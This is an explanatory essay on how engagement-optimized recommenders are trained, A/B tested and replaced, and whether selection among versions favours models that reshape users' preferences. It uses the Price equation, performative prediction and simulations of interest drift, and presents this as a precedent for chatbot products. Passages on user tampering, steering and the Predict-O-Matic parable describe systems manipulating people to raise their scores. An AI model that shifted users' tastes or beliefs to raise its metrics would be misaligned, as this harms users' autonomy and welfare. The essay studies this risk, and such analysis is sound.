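# Engagement-optimized recommender systems as a precedent for AI products that reshape their users' preferences through selection

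## How recommenders are trained, tested and replaced

A recommender system is software that chooses and ranks the items, such as videos, posts or products, that a user sees. Social networks, music services and online shops run them. Most of these companies judge their recommenders by engagement, which means measured use of the product, such as clicks, watch time, messages sent and days active. Engineers typically train the model inside a recommender to predict a person's response to the next item. The company then tests versions of the model on live users for days or weeks to decide which one to keep.

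Some AI safety researchers see a risk in the difference between how recommenders are trained and how they are tested. A model trained on the next click is not rewarded for anything its users do next week. But if one version happens to change what people want in a way that makes them use the product more, that version may do better in a two-week comparison and become the basis of the next one. Companies can also choose between versions of a chatbot by usage, so recommenders may offer a precedent for products built on language models, the systems that produce chatbots' text.

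### From candidates to a ranked feed

The code that X (2026), the social network, published for its "For You" feed sets out the path of a single recommendation. When a user opens the feed, the software gathers candidates: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts from everyone else that resemble what the user has engaged with before. Filters throw out duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from a blocked account. A neural network then reads the user's engagement history and estimates, for each remaining post, the probability of 15 different actions, among them liking, replying, clicking, muting the author and reporting the post. The software combines these into one number:

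score = Σ weight × P(action)

The recommender scores each post using positive weights for likes and shares and negative weights for blocks and reports. It then lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, sorts the posts and keeps the top ones.

Changing the weights can reorder posts even when the model's predictions stay the same. Suppose, with invented weights, that a click counts 1, a reply 5 and a block −50. A post with a 20% chance of a click, 1% of a reply and 0.1% of a block scores 0.20 + 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.20. A second post with a 10% chance of a click, 4% of a reply and no chance of a block scores 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30, so it ranks first. If the weight on replies is cut to 1, the first post scores 0.16 and the second 0.14, and the order flips.

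Platforms split recommendation into stages because running a large model over every item would take too much computation. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes one model that generates candidates and another that ranks them. At a music service that *Gryphon* (2026) describes, more than 15 candidate generators collected 10,000 candidates, of which 3,000 reached the final ranker.

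The model learns these probabilities from logs of whether people clicked on the items they were shown. Engineers adjust the model until its predictions fit the logs. A common penalty for bad predictions is the log-loss, which is −log p when the person clicks and −log(1 − p) when they don't, where p is the predicted probability of a click. For a prediction of 80%, the penalty is 0.22 if the person clicks and 1.61 if they don't. The formula doesn't account for what the person does later. A model trained this way, only on the immediate result of each output, is called a myopic model.

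### From logs to launch and back

It is unusually easy to trace how one version of a recommender replaces another at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. In 2025 its production ranker consisted of tens of models that proposed hundreds of possible lists of videos, plus an evaluator that picked one. In *GoalRank*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out to replace this system with a single large model. They first trained a reward model on logged feedback to predict how a user would respond to a given list of videos. They then gathered competing lists for each user, compared them using the reward model's scores, and trained the new model, GoalRank, to favour the lists that scored highest.

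The researchers then ran an A/B test, which assigns users at random to different versions of a product and compares the results. They split users into eight groups of tens of millions each. Some users kept the old system, some got GoalRank alone, and some got a hybrid in which GoalRank handled 30% of the traffic. After at least 14 days, GoalRank alone had raised time spent in the app by 0.149% over the old system, and the hybrid had raised it by 0.092%. Kuaishou launched the hybrid to all its users, although GoalRank alone had raised time spent more.

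By the following spring, GoalRank was the baseline for testing new versions. *From Local Indices to Global Identifiers* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 14-day test of a successor, GloRank, on 7.8% of traffic, with GoalRank serving a control group of the same size. Watch time rose by 0.095% and the number of active devices by 0.030%. The team took the extra devices as a sign of better retention, the share of users who come back after a stated interval. These effects are tiny, but on a platform with more than 400 million daily users, 0.03% is on the order of 120,000 people.

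A launched version also shapes the data that trains the next. Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, writes the cycle as

Mₜ = F(Mₜ₋₁, Dₜ₋₁)

where M is the model, D is the data collected while the previous model was making recommendations, and F is the training procedure. The new model starts from the old one and learns from people's responses to what the old one showed them. A succession of versions in which each inherits weights, design or training data from the one before is a lineage. The Kuaishou rankers fit the description: the hybrid kept the old system running inside it, and GloRank's training, like GoalRank's, compares groups of lists by a reward model's scores. The outer selection loop is the repeated process of testing versions, keeping the one that scores best and building the next from it.

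Retraining can enlarge an effect after launch. Tencent tested a new retrieval model on 6% of traffic for two weeks, according to *TGR* (2026), and then put it into full production while holding some users back for comparison. Over the longer period the gains in click-through rate and reading time were larger than in the test. One likely reason is that the new model surfaced obscure items. The ranking models further down the line had seen few of them in past logs and probably scored them too low at first. (A longer window also gives a less noisy estimate, so the size of the increase is hard to interpret.)

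A/B tests can also select the worse algorithm. Both arms of a test usually feed one shared pool of training data, and Li, Wang and Wang (2025) proved in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* that this can reverse the result. For example, an algorithm that always shows whatever has done best so far does badly on its own, because it can settle on a mediocre option early and never discover better ones. When it is tested alongside a rival that keeps trying new options, it learns from the rival's experiments without taking the losses from experimenting itself. It can therefore win the test, leading the company to launch it even though it is the worse algorithm.

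### Two objectives

Engineers train a recommendation model to minimize a loss, but people choose between models by a different metric. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) describes both at Instagram, which runs more than 1,000 recommendation models. Engineers there check a model's predictions in two ways. Calibration is the predicted click rate divided by the actual one, so 1 is perfect. Normalized entropy is the model's average log-loss divided by that of a forecaster who gives every item the average click rate; lower is better. Both measure how accurately the model predicts single actions. When a team decides whether to launch a new model, it looks instead at measures such as time spent on the app. Meta's engineers write that doubling the computing cost might be worthwhile for a 1% rise in time spent, but probably not for 0.05%.

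GoalRank has the same split. Its reward model rates one list at a time, while the test that decided whether it would be adopted ran for at least two weeks and measured total time in the app. Users stay in the arm they are assigned to, so the first week's effects on them carry over into the second week's results. Some tests are designed to measure longer-term effects. *SWIM* (2026), another Kuaishou project, reports a seven-day test judged on time in the app (up 0.351%) and seven-day retention (up 0.048%).

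Companies run the loop at very different speeds. Instagram's launch tooling raised its pace from a few launches a week to more than ten. At Airbnb, a typical test lasts three weeks. A ranking model can launch there only if it stays within a set of guardrails and improves key business metrics with a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a gap at least that large would arise by chance less than one time in twenty if the versions were equally good. Such launches are "very rare", according to *JourneyFormer* (2026).

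The length of observation matters more when users change slowly. *X-split Argus* (2026) describes an advertising model that beat its predecessor by 2.96% on clicks in a seven-day test. A reverse test, which puts some users back on the old version, confirmed the gain a month after launch. *KuaFu* (2026) reports a rollout from 1% to 100% of traffic over four weeks, after which the company kept 5% of users on the old system for ten more months and measured a 1.37% difference in sales. That comparison could detect a change in taste that takes half a year to develop, which the seven-day test that the advertising model had to pass would miss.

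People also choose the training loss. The online retailer in *Clicks Versus Conversion* (2025) could train its "similar items" recommender to predict clicks, additions to the shopping cart or orders. People may also choose a version for reasons other than engagement. Gryphon's appeal was simplicity, since one generator could do the work of more than 15 without a statistically significant change in listening time. Engagement therefore influences a lineage unevenly, and the strength of its influence depends partly on the detailed history of platform metrics.

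### What counts as a change in preferences

An induced preference shift occurs when the system's outputs change what a user wants. Engagement data cannot directly identify such a shift, because several other things produce the same numbers.

Suppose a video app starts recommending chess, and a month later its users click on chess videos twice as often. They may have come to enjoy chess more, which would be a shift in preferences. They may always have been inclined to enjoy it but not known that the app had good chess channels, in which case they gained information and their tastes didn't change. They may have fallen into the habit of opening the app at lunch and tapping the first thing on the screen, without liking chess any more than before. Or no individual may have changed, and the average rose because people bored by chess left and chess players joined.

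Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, draw part of this distinction. They define auto-induced distributional shift as a change in the data a learning system receives that is caused by its own behaviour. The user base can change, as when an outlet with inflammatory content attracts people with extreme views and puts off moderates, or a given user's interest in different kinds of content can change. The second category is broader than preferences. In one of their examples, people find a false news story more accurate if they have seen it before, which is a change in belief and only perhaps in taste.

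A test's result can also depend on how long it runs. *Lessons Learned at Instagram Stories and Feed Machine Learning* (2018) describes tests in which a new version raised engagement in the early days and then drifted back to neutral. It attributes the early gain to novelty, because long-running models stick too closely to what has worked and almost any change brings in something new. Some effects took more than a month to level off. So a two-week gain may be a passing reaction, and even a lasting gain may reflect habit rather than a change in preferences. To isolate preferences, researchers have to follow the same people, including those who quit, and find out what they choose when they have the same options and information as everyone else, preferably outside the app.

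### Russell's claim and the routes it combines

The best-known statement of the worry is in *Human Compatible* (2019), where the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that the solution for an algorithm built to maximize clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to find what people like. In his view, people with more extreme political views are easier to predict, so the algorithm learns to push users in that direction, much as any rational agent alters its surroundings to get more reward. Sceptics reply that any gain from doing this would be much smaller than the gain from showing people what they already like.

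The argument also depends on users being predictably interested in something the platform can supply. Predictability alone does not produce clicks, because a person who reliably ignores everything on the screen is perfectly predictable and never clicks. That person would be ideal, however, for a system scored on the accuracy of its forecasts, such as the one Krueger and colleagues discuss.

Russell's wording conflates three ways a recommender can make users more predictable. One is planning, where a model trained on total reward over weeks learns to show users things that change their opinions or tastes because doing so raises its later reward. Researchers call this user tampering. Russell's comparison with a rational agent fits this route best.

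Selection can favor models that change their users even when no model plans to do so. Each model only predicts the next click, but the versions differ in their side effects on users, and the outer selection loop keeps the ones whose side effects raise the metric. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to change users is hidden from a short-sighted learner, which behaves as if changing them had no benefit. An outer loop that compares results over a longer period can reveal that incentive.

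Recommendations can also narrow through drift. A recommender shows a narrow range of items, people click on what they see, the next model learns from those clicks, and the range narrows again. Franklin (2022) argues that narrow recommendations make users more predictable in this way, often without anyone intending it, and that this change suits the system's owners. But a change can suit the owners even if it played no part in which version they chose.

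The three routes need different remedies. Training a planner only on immediate results should remove its incentive to tamper, but would not affect selection among versions. If the company instead picked versions at random, selection would stop but drift would continue. Evidence that a feed changed someone's tastes is consistent with all three routes.

That leaves three questions to answer separately. The first is whether the system shifts preferences, which an experiment can address by randomly assigning people to different feeds and later measuring what they want. The second is whether versions are kept because they shift preferences. Answering it requires evidence that the winning version won because it changed its users, not just that it changed them. Published A/B results such as Kuaishou's show that people stayed longer but don't establish why. The third is whether the same process operates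 on language models. That depends on whether developers repeatedly choose between chatbot versions by usage, whether each version inherits from the last, and whether conversation with a chatbot changes what people want in ways that bring them back.

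## Theory: when choosing between versions rewards changing the user

For the outer selection loop to favour versions that change their users, versions must differ in how they affect users, successors must inherit those effects, and the effects must change the test's deciding metric before the test ends.

Recommenders probably meet the conditions on variation and inheritance. Two models can predict clicks equally well but put different videos first, and people who watch a lot of one kind may form different habits from those who watch the other. Each new version inherits weights, logs and design choices from earlier ones. An effect caused by a quirk in one set of weights may vanish when engineers retrain the model from scratch, but one caused by a design choice, such as counting replies heavily in the ranking, lasts until someone changes the design. The timing condition is harder to meet, because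 tastes may change more slowly than companies run tests.

Biologists calculate how far selection moves a trait with an equation that George Price published in 1970:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is a version's effect on its users, such as the daily rise in the chance that they come back, and w is the number of successors that engineers build from that version. A bar marks an average over versions, Cov is the covariance across versions, and Δz is the change in z from a version to its successors. The selection term, Cov(w, z) / w̄, is positive when versions that change their users more also have more successors. It is zero when all versions affect users alike, or when a version's effect on users is unrelated to how many successors it has. The other term accounts for how successors' effects on users differ from those of the version they came from.

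Suppose a company runs two versions side by side. Version A has no effect on the chance that people return, and version B raises it by 0.01 a day, so the average effect is 0.005. If the company drops A and builds two successors from B, then w is 0 for A and 2 for B, the selection term is 0.005, and the average effect rises to 0.01. If retraining also removes half of B's effect, the other term is −0.005 and the average stays at 0.005.

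The selection term can be positive even if the company didn't keep B because of its effect on users. B might also have ranked videos better and been kept for that alone, and the covariance would be the same.

### Two short-sighted versions

Suppose each user of version A opens the app on any given day with probability 0.50 and clicks 10 times per visit. Version B earns only 9.8 clicks per visit. Its users also start with a 0.50 chance of opening the app, but that chance rises by 0.01 a day and reaches 0.63 on day 14. Over a test of T days, the expected number of clicks per user is

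A: 5T

B: 9.8 × [0.50T + 0.01 × T(T − 1)/2]

| Length of test | Clicks per user, A | Clicks per user, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5.00 | 4.90 |
| 3 days | 15.00 | 14.99 |
| 4 days | 20.00 | 20.19 |
| 7 days | 35.00 | 36.36 |
| 14 days | 70.00 | 77.52 |

A wins tests of up to three days, and B wins from four days on. Neither model represents the future, and engineers could have trained both on the next click alone. By that standard, A is better on every visit. B wins the longer tests because they add up results across visits, and B's users visit more often.

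The length of the test also affects whether the company can detect B's lead. After four days B leads by 0.9%. Even if the only randomness came from whether people open the app, the company would need more than 40,000 users in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting that lead at the usual 5% significance level. After 14 days the lead is 11%, and fewer than 100 users per arm would be enough. Real effects on users are likely to be much smaller than B's, so a platform with hundreds of millions of users can select on changes that a small company would never detect.

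### When the habit pays off too late

If B's users instead open the app with probability 0.50 throughout the two-week test, and that probability rises to 0.60 only after the test ends, A wins the test by 70 clicks to 68.6.

Suppose the company then tests the same two versions again, with users newly assigned at random. Half the users in each arm come from B's old group and bring the new habit. The average chance of a visit is now 0.55 in both arms, and A wins again, by 77.0 clicks to 75.5. If the company had given B to everyone, it would eventually have collected 82.3 clicks per user every two weeks. The company never sees this gain in its tests, because users with the habit are split evenly between the two arms.

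*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) uses the same kind of cancellation on purpose. A forecaster can improve its accuracy score by steering a decision-maker towards whichever action has the most predictable outcome. Hudson's remedy is to use two forecasters and reward each with its own score minus the other's. Making the outcome easier to predict then raises both scores equally, so the gain cancels out. Context swapping, Krueger and colleagues' proposal to shuffle users between learners, rests on similar reasoning. A/B tests produce this cancellation only by accident, and only for effects that appear after users change arms, so version B keeps whatever it gains inside the test window.

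Several practices could lengthen the measurement window. If a company keeps the same people in the same arm through successive tests, B's results include the effects of habits that B formed months earlier. A long-running holdout group, such as the users whom KuaFu's developers kept on the old system, can also reveal slow effects. But the holdout affects which versions the company builds on only if someone acts on the result, for example by withdrawing a version that looked good at launch. By then the company may have built several successors on that version.

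Another practice is to choose the version with the best forecast of long-term value. A company can base the forecast on past users, by finding which early behaviour predicts still being active a year later. Suppose people who open the app more often in their second week tend to stay for a year. A version that makes people open it slightly more often that week would then get credit for a year of visits that nobody has yet observed. The forecast lets a short test account for distant effects, but it is reliable only if the old correlation holds for the new version. People who came back often because they liked the service may behave differently from people whom a new version has nudged into doing so.

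Competition between firms has no fixed end date, and nobody reassigns a firm's users at random, so a firm whose product slowly forms habits keeps the users who have them. Hudson lists economic competition, along with population-based training (in which engineers copy the better performers among many models), as a pressure that could lead models to exploit their influence even if nobody trained them to. Competition is an imprecise form of selection, though, because there are few large platforms, they differ in hundreds of ways, and they fail for reasons unrelated to their recommenders.

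Competition also weakens firms' power to change their users, even though it might select for firms that use that power. *Performative Power* (2022) defines a firm's power over its users by how much their behaviour changes in response to the firm's actions, such as updating a model. That power falls when users can go elsewhere. If a firm makes its feed less enjoyable in order to reshape users' tastes, they may leave before their tastes change.

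### When the arms share their data

Reassignment spreads one version's influence over both arms of the next test. Shared training data can spread it over both arms of the current one. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias. In their model, an algorithm's results depend partly on how informative its training data are. Suppose half the users get each algorithm, everyone's clicks go into one pool, and the pool helps both algorithms equally. Then the pool cancels out of the comparison, and the test misses the whole advantage of the algorithm that generates better data. The bias is

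W × (γ₀ − γ₁)

where γ₀ and γ₁ measure how useful the data from the old and new algorithms are, and W measures how much one user's data informs another's recommendations.

Brennan and colleagues simulated 100 users and 1,000 items over 100 periods, and compared four recommendation methods in pairs. In the worst cases, an ordinary test overstated how often users took up a method's recommendations by nearly a factor of ten. They also examined a live test that gave a quarter of countries an algorithm favouring recently published content. Among the countries that kept the old algorithm, engagement with recent content rose more where users' viewing overlapped more with that of the treated countries, suggesting that data had leaked from one arm to the other. This is a correlation across countries, and the researchers don't regard it as rigorous proof.

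A leak of this kind would weaken selection for versions that change users. Suppose version B gets its users interested in chess. Their clicks enter the shared logs, and after engineers retrain version A on those logs, A starts recommending chess to similar people in its own arm. Some of them become interested too, so the two arms grow more alike and the test understates B's effect on its users.

Keeping each arm's data separate reduces the leak, but each model learns from less data, which may reduce one model's performance more than the other's. Assigning whole clusters of similar users to the same arm works to the extent that the clusters are separate. Companies can also alternate all users between versions A and B each week. This is the worst of these designs for measuring effects on habits, because habits that users form during B's week raise A's numbers the next week.

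The direction of the test's error depends on why the worse algorithm is worse. The reversal that Li, Wang and Wang proved occurs when that algorithm tries new options too rarely. If it tries them too often, the test still picks the right winner. Li and colleagues also suggest a check that companies can make while raising a new version's traffic in steps, as they usually do. If overall performance falls as the apparent winner gets more traffic, the test probably picked the wrong version.

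Small tests at Roblox, the games platform, seem to have favoured the existing version. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe a new thumbnail format that showed no significant effect in tests before each of two launches and a positive effect after both. They attribute this to creators redesigning their thumbnails only once the format was live, and to popular items needing a large audience to take off. They report that the effects of changes to ranking objectives also grew after launch, but give no figures. If they are right, a version that changes people's tastes through trends, friends or creators will look weaker in a 5% test than it is, so it may never be launched.

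### The parable and the theorem

AI safety researchers were discussing systems that gain by changing what they predict before machine learning had a general theory of them. In Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", from October 2019 and listed on the LessWrong forum's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* page, a machine that exists only to make accurate forecasts ends up interfering with the world. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* classifies the ways this happens. People act on the forecasts, so a forecast that stocks will rise makes them rise. A simple world is easier to forecast accurately, so a grim but reliable outcome scores better than an uncertain one. And a part of the machine that has begun to manipulate its outputs can survive, even though this makes it somewhat less accurate, because it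 also produces useful information and "therefore, the learning algorithm keeps you around". Version B could be kept in the same way because it also ranks better.

A commenter on *Tournesol YouTube and AI Risk*, a post that applies the parable to YouTube's recommender, objects that engineers score models on past data, which the models cannot affect. A model that allowed for the influence of its own forecasts would fit such data worse. This is a good objection to the idea that a single round of ordinary training produces a manipulator, but it doesn't cover repeated rounds in which each model learns from people who have already reacted to the last one. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes how operators might ask a forecaster the same question repeatedly, with each answer accounting for the reaction to the previous one, until the answers stop changing. The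 final answer is then a self-fulfilling prophecy, even though the forecaster has no concept of itself and wasn't trying to produce one.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, turned this process into mathematics. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, ℓ for its loss, and D(θ) for the data that people generate once the model is live. Retraining picks the model with the lowest loss on the data that the previous model produced:

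θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

If this process converges, it reaches a stable point, where the model is already the best fit to the data it generates and retraining returns the same model. The performative optimum is instead the θ with the lowest loss when each candidate is evaluated on the data it generates, D(θ), including any changes it caused.

The paper's example is a biased coin, but a video feed works as well. Suppose a model predicts that chess fans will click a chess video with probability 0.5 + θ and that everyone else will click with probability 0.5 − θ. The true probabilities are 0.5 + (0.2 + 0.1θ) and 0.5 − (0.2 + 0.1θ), because acting on the predictions pushes the two groups slightly further apart. A company that starts at θ = 0 and retrains repeatedly gets θ = 0.2, then 0.22, then 0.222. With a base difference of μ and an influence of ε, the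 stable point is μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.222 here, and the optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.25.

At the stable point, the model predicts that 72.2% of fans will click, and 72.2% do. At the optimum, it predicts 75%, but only 72.5% click. Despite this bias, its average squared error is slightly lower (0.2000 against 0.2006), because exaggerating the difference between the groups has made the real difference bigger, and people are easier to predict when their chance of clicking is further from 50%. Russell's claim about predictable users therefore has a precise counterpart here, though the gain from exploiting it is tiny.

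Retraining is sure to reach the stable point only under certain conditions. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does so if

ε < γ/β

where ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, γ how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. In the chess example the distance shrinks to a tenth each time.

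Hudson gives a case where retraining never settles. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% risk without the care and a 20% risk with it. If the model predicts 90%, these patients get the care, 20% of them die, and retraining lowers the prediction to 20%. The care then stops, the death rate returns to 90%, and retraining raises the prediction again. The performative optimum, which is the most accurate prediction available, is worse. It is exactly 70%, the highest prediction that still withholds the care and therefore the closest to the 90% death rate that results.

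The theorem doesn't directly cover modern recommenders. It requires the loss to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere and has a single minimum. The loss of a deep neural network is not strongly convex in its parameters. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that the guarantee no longer holds if any of the theorem's assumptions fails, although retraining may still settle in practice.

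### Why testing differs from retraining

Retraining takes the data as given in every round, so it doesn't seek the optimum. Finding the optimum requires deploying different models and comparing how each performs on the data that results from its use. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes a family of methods that deploy small variations on the current model and move in whichever direction improves results. A series of A/B tests is a rough version of the same search. A company's retraining might therefore settle at the stable point while its A/B tests keep moving successive models towards the optimum, which exploits the models' influence on the data.

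Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performance of a new model θ, relative to the current model φ, into two parts:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Risk means average loss. The term Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the average loss the new model would have if people stayed as they are, and lowering it is learning. The bracketed term is the change in average loss that results from the new model changing the data, and lowering it is steering. A live test measures only the total, so it can't show how much of an improvement came from learning and how much from steering.

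How strongly the search rewards changing users depends on how much the system can influence them. For a strongly convex loss that changes at a rate of at most L as the data change, Perdomo and colleagues proved that the stable point and the optimum lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, so the two nearly coincide when influence is weak. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner similarly show that the most a firm can gain by steering is proportional to its performative power. In a simple model, personalized predictions increase that power, while two firms that offer perfect substitutes have none. Social networks are far from perfect substitutes, since people's friends and viewing histories don't move with them when they switch.

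A series of small improvements may also end at a version that is only locally best, because performance after deployment can have dips and peaks even when the loss is well behaved. The basic theory also assumes that the same model always generates the same data. Version B violates this assumption because its users change from day to day during the test. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an extension that evaluates a model on the data it generates once the population has settled, but a two-week test usually ends well before then.

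### What a rise in retention can mean

Retention can improve when a service has become worse and nobody's preferences have changed, even though it seems like a better metric than clicks because people presumably come back to a service they value. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) models a service that people join at a steady rate and leave with probability (1 − q)(1 − e) in each period. Here q is the quality of a person's recommendations, and e represents personal factors that the recommender can't observe, such as personality or wealth.

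In Ma's simulation the recommender can tell two segments of users apart. The old algorithm gives one segment a quality of 0.75 and the other 0.25. A new algorithm cuts the first figure to about 0.70 and raises the second to about 0.44. Ma's formulas give the following results for a one-period test and for the long run:

| | Old algorithm | New algorithm, in the test | New algorithm, in the long run |
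|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 0.625 | 0.637 | 0.611 |
| Share of users who leave per period | 14.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |

The new algorithm wins the test on both measures but then leaves the service with 3.5% fewer users than before. The improvement in the poorly served segment shows up quickly, while the slight damage to the much larger well-served segment, which starts at 75% of users, takes longer to build up. The well-served segment's share eventually falls to about 65%, so the average user is different even though no individual has changed.

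The way a company counts its users can mislead it in a similar way within a single test. Suppose half of 100 users open an app with probability 0.7 each day and the other half with probability 0.3, for an average of 0.50. A new version drives away 40 of the less frequent users. The average among the remaining 60 is 0.63, which matches version B's result on day 14, but daily visits have fallen from 50 to 38. If the company divides visits by active users instead of by everyone it assigned to the version, including those who quit, it will mistake this loss for an improvement.

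Careful counting removes that illusion, but the click total can still mislead. Suppose nobody quits version B, and its users' chance of opening the app really rises from 0.50 to 0.63. B may have served people better every day, or it may have left them with a new taste, a habit or better information. Each would produce the same 77.5 clicks in 14 days, so a company that launches the version with the most clicks will launch B whichever is true.

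The size of a gain in engagement also doesn't indicate how much people benefit. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that recommends two items at a time. Everyone moderately likes popular items, while a few people love niche items and the rest dislike them. When those few are rare enough, the platform maximizes engagement by never showing niche items. If the platform gives substantial weight to the future, a policy that tries niche items on each new user, and drops them if the user isn't interested, lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises users' total benefit by 53%. Tastes are fixed in this model, so the whole difference comes from how well the platform serves them. Kuaishou's launch tests measured gains and losses of about 0.1%, and at that scale a platform that tests only engagement could reject a version that would have made people much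 better off.

A company could learn more by moving both groups to version A when the test ends and continuing to track them. If B's former users immediately drop back to 0.50, B was probably just a better service. If they stay near 0.63, B had a lasting effect, though not necessarily on their tastes.

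## Simulations of recommenders that look only at the next click

In a simulation, researchers can read users' tastes directly because they wrote those tastes into the program. They can also leave out the outer selection loop, in which someone chooses between versions of the recommender. Even without that loop, a recommender that learns only from the next click can change its users or narrow what they consume.

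### Drift without selection

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulated one user and a catalogue of 100 items. The user has an interest score μ for each item, which starts between −1 and 1. At every step the recommender shows five items, and the user clicks each one with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−μ))

A click raises the user's interest in that item by a small step, and a failure to click lowers it by the same amount. The step is at most 0.01 and differs between items. (For about half of them it is negative, so clicking wears the interest out.)

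If a user's interest in an item is 1, the user clicks it 73% of the time. Interest therefore rises more often than it falls, and with a step of 0.01 it grows by an average of 0.0046 per showing. As interest grows, clicks become more likely and the growth speeds up. After about 160 showings, interest has reached 2 and the user clicks 88% of the time. Jiang and colleagues call interests degenerate if they end up arbitrarily far from where they started. They proved that, under mild conditions, this happens to the user's interest in any item that the recommender keeps showing forever.

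The simulation then compared five recommenders over 5,000 steps. Showing items at random caused the slowest drift. Drift was faster with two standard learning algorithms, which estimate click rates and sometimes show items they have little data on. It was faster still with an "oracle" that had exact data on the user's current interests and always showed the five items that interested the user most. Drift was fastest with a recommender that was given the amount by which each item shifts the user's interest and showed the items with the largest shifts, a strategy that also earns the most clicks in the long run. Every recommender except the random one soon narrowed the user's top interests to about five items.

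The oracle matters most here because it is entirely myopic. It shows only what the user likes best now, yet it shifts interests faster than less accurate recommenders do. If real users respond in the same way, a company that selects only for accurate prediction will tend to keep versions that shift tastes faster. However, adding a little random noise to the oracle's choices sped up the drift, because it introduced items whose appeal grew more quickly than that of the original five. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the drift.

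Adding new items can stop the drift, because a user's interest in an item can keep drifting only if the item keeps appearing. With the random recommender and one of the learning algorithms, interests stopped drifting when the catalogue grew slowly. The other learning algorithm needed a catalogue that grew steadily. With the two all-knowing recommenders, interests drifted however fast the catalogue grew.

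These results all depend on an assumed rule linking clicks to interest. Users' real interests are hidden, so nobody can directly check whether they follow it. *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems* (2021), which adds random shifts in users' interests to the analysis, notes that researchers still lack a full account of when such feedback loops arise.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) instead simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. They compared recommenders trained once with recommenders retrained at every step on the behaviour that earlier recommendations had produced. To measure how alike users became, they paired each user with the one the system rated most similar, then divided the number of items both had consumed by the number at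 least one of them had consumed. The benchmark was an ideal recommender with perfect information about how much each user would enjoy each item.

After a single round of training, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With constant retraining, it kept rising, but users didn't enjoy their items any more than before. The users whom the system served worst also tended to have the most excess overlap with their partners. Retraining can therefore make people behave more alike without changing their tastes.

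*T-RECS* (2021), a software tool for building such simulations, reproduced this pattern with 400 runs per recommender. This confirmation is weaker than 400 runs might suggest, because the original description left many details open and the T-RECS team ruled out many possible set-ups and chose the one whose results looked most like the original. The team also added simulated creators who make more of whatever users have just clicked. Each creator's output narrowed over time, even when the site recommended items at random, so some of the narrowing that seems to come from the recommender may come from the creators.

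In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, a more recent simulation study, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started from the real purchase histories of 1,021 Amazon customers and listening histories of 366 users of Last.fm, a music site. They retrained eight recommenders every month for 24 simulated months and varied the adoption rate, the probability that a user picks from the recommended list instead of choosing alone. Individual users' consumption became steadily more concentrated on a few items at every adoption rate.

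Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this decline in variety to the feedback loop between users and recommenders. But variety also declined in their simulations with zero adoption, where nobody follows a recommendation. That decline must come from their model of independent choice, which draws 40% of a user's options from that user's own past favourites and another 40% from items popular with everyone. Comparing adoption rates is a better guide to what the recommender adds, and on Last.fm, users who relied more on recommendations ended up with more evenly spread listening, not less. Demand across all Amazon users did become more concentrated. With one recommender, the Gini coefficient of purchases (0 if every item sells equally, close to 1 if a few items take nearly everything) rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. These figures describe what people consumed, which may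 not reflect what they had come to want.

### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued

None of these simulations includes selection between versions of the recommender. Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop that selects between versions, and compared the same learners with and without it.

An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance. Otherwise, it is *hidden* from that learner. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

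A news recommender scored on the accuracy of its predictions would do better if its least predictable readers left, so it has an incentive to drive them away. Training on the current click alone keeps this incentive hidden, but an outer loop that scores recommenders after some readers have left can reveal it. Even then, a recommender may not drive those readers away, because working out which articles would do so may be too hard, or because predicting better may raise its score more.

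A recommender that never drives anyone away may have no incentive to do so, or it may be too weak or too briefly trained to act on one. These explanations are hard to tell apart in a realistic system, so Krueger and colleagues built what they call unit tests, environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

Hiding the incentive to change users' tastes also doesn't guarantee that those tastes stay the same, since a recommender with no such incentive can still change them by accident, as Jiang's oracle does. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive to rewarding a system for keeping tastes as they are, because people also change their minds for good reasons, such as hearing a sound argument.

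### Population-based training

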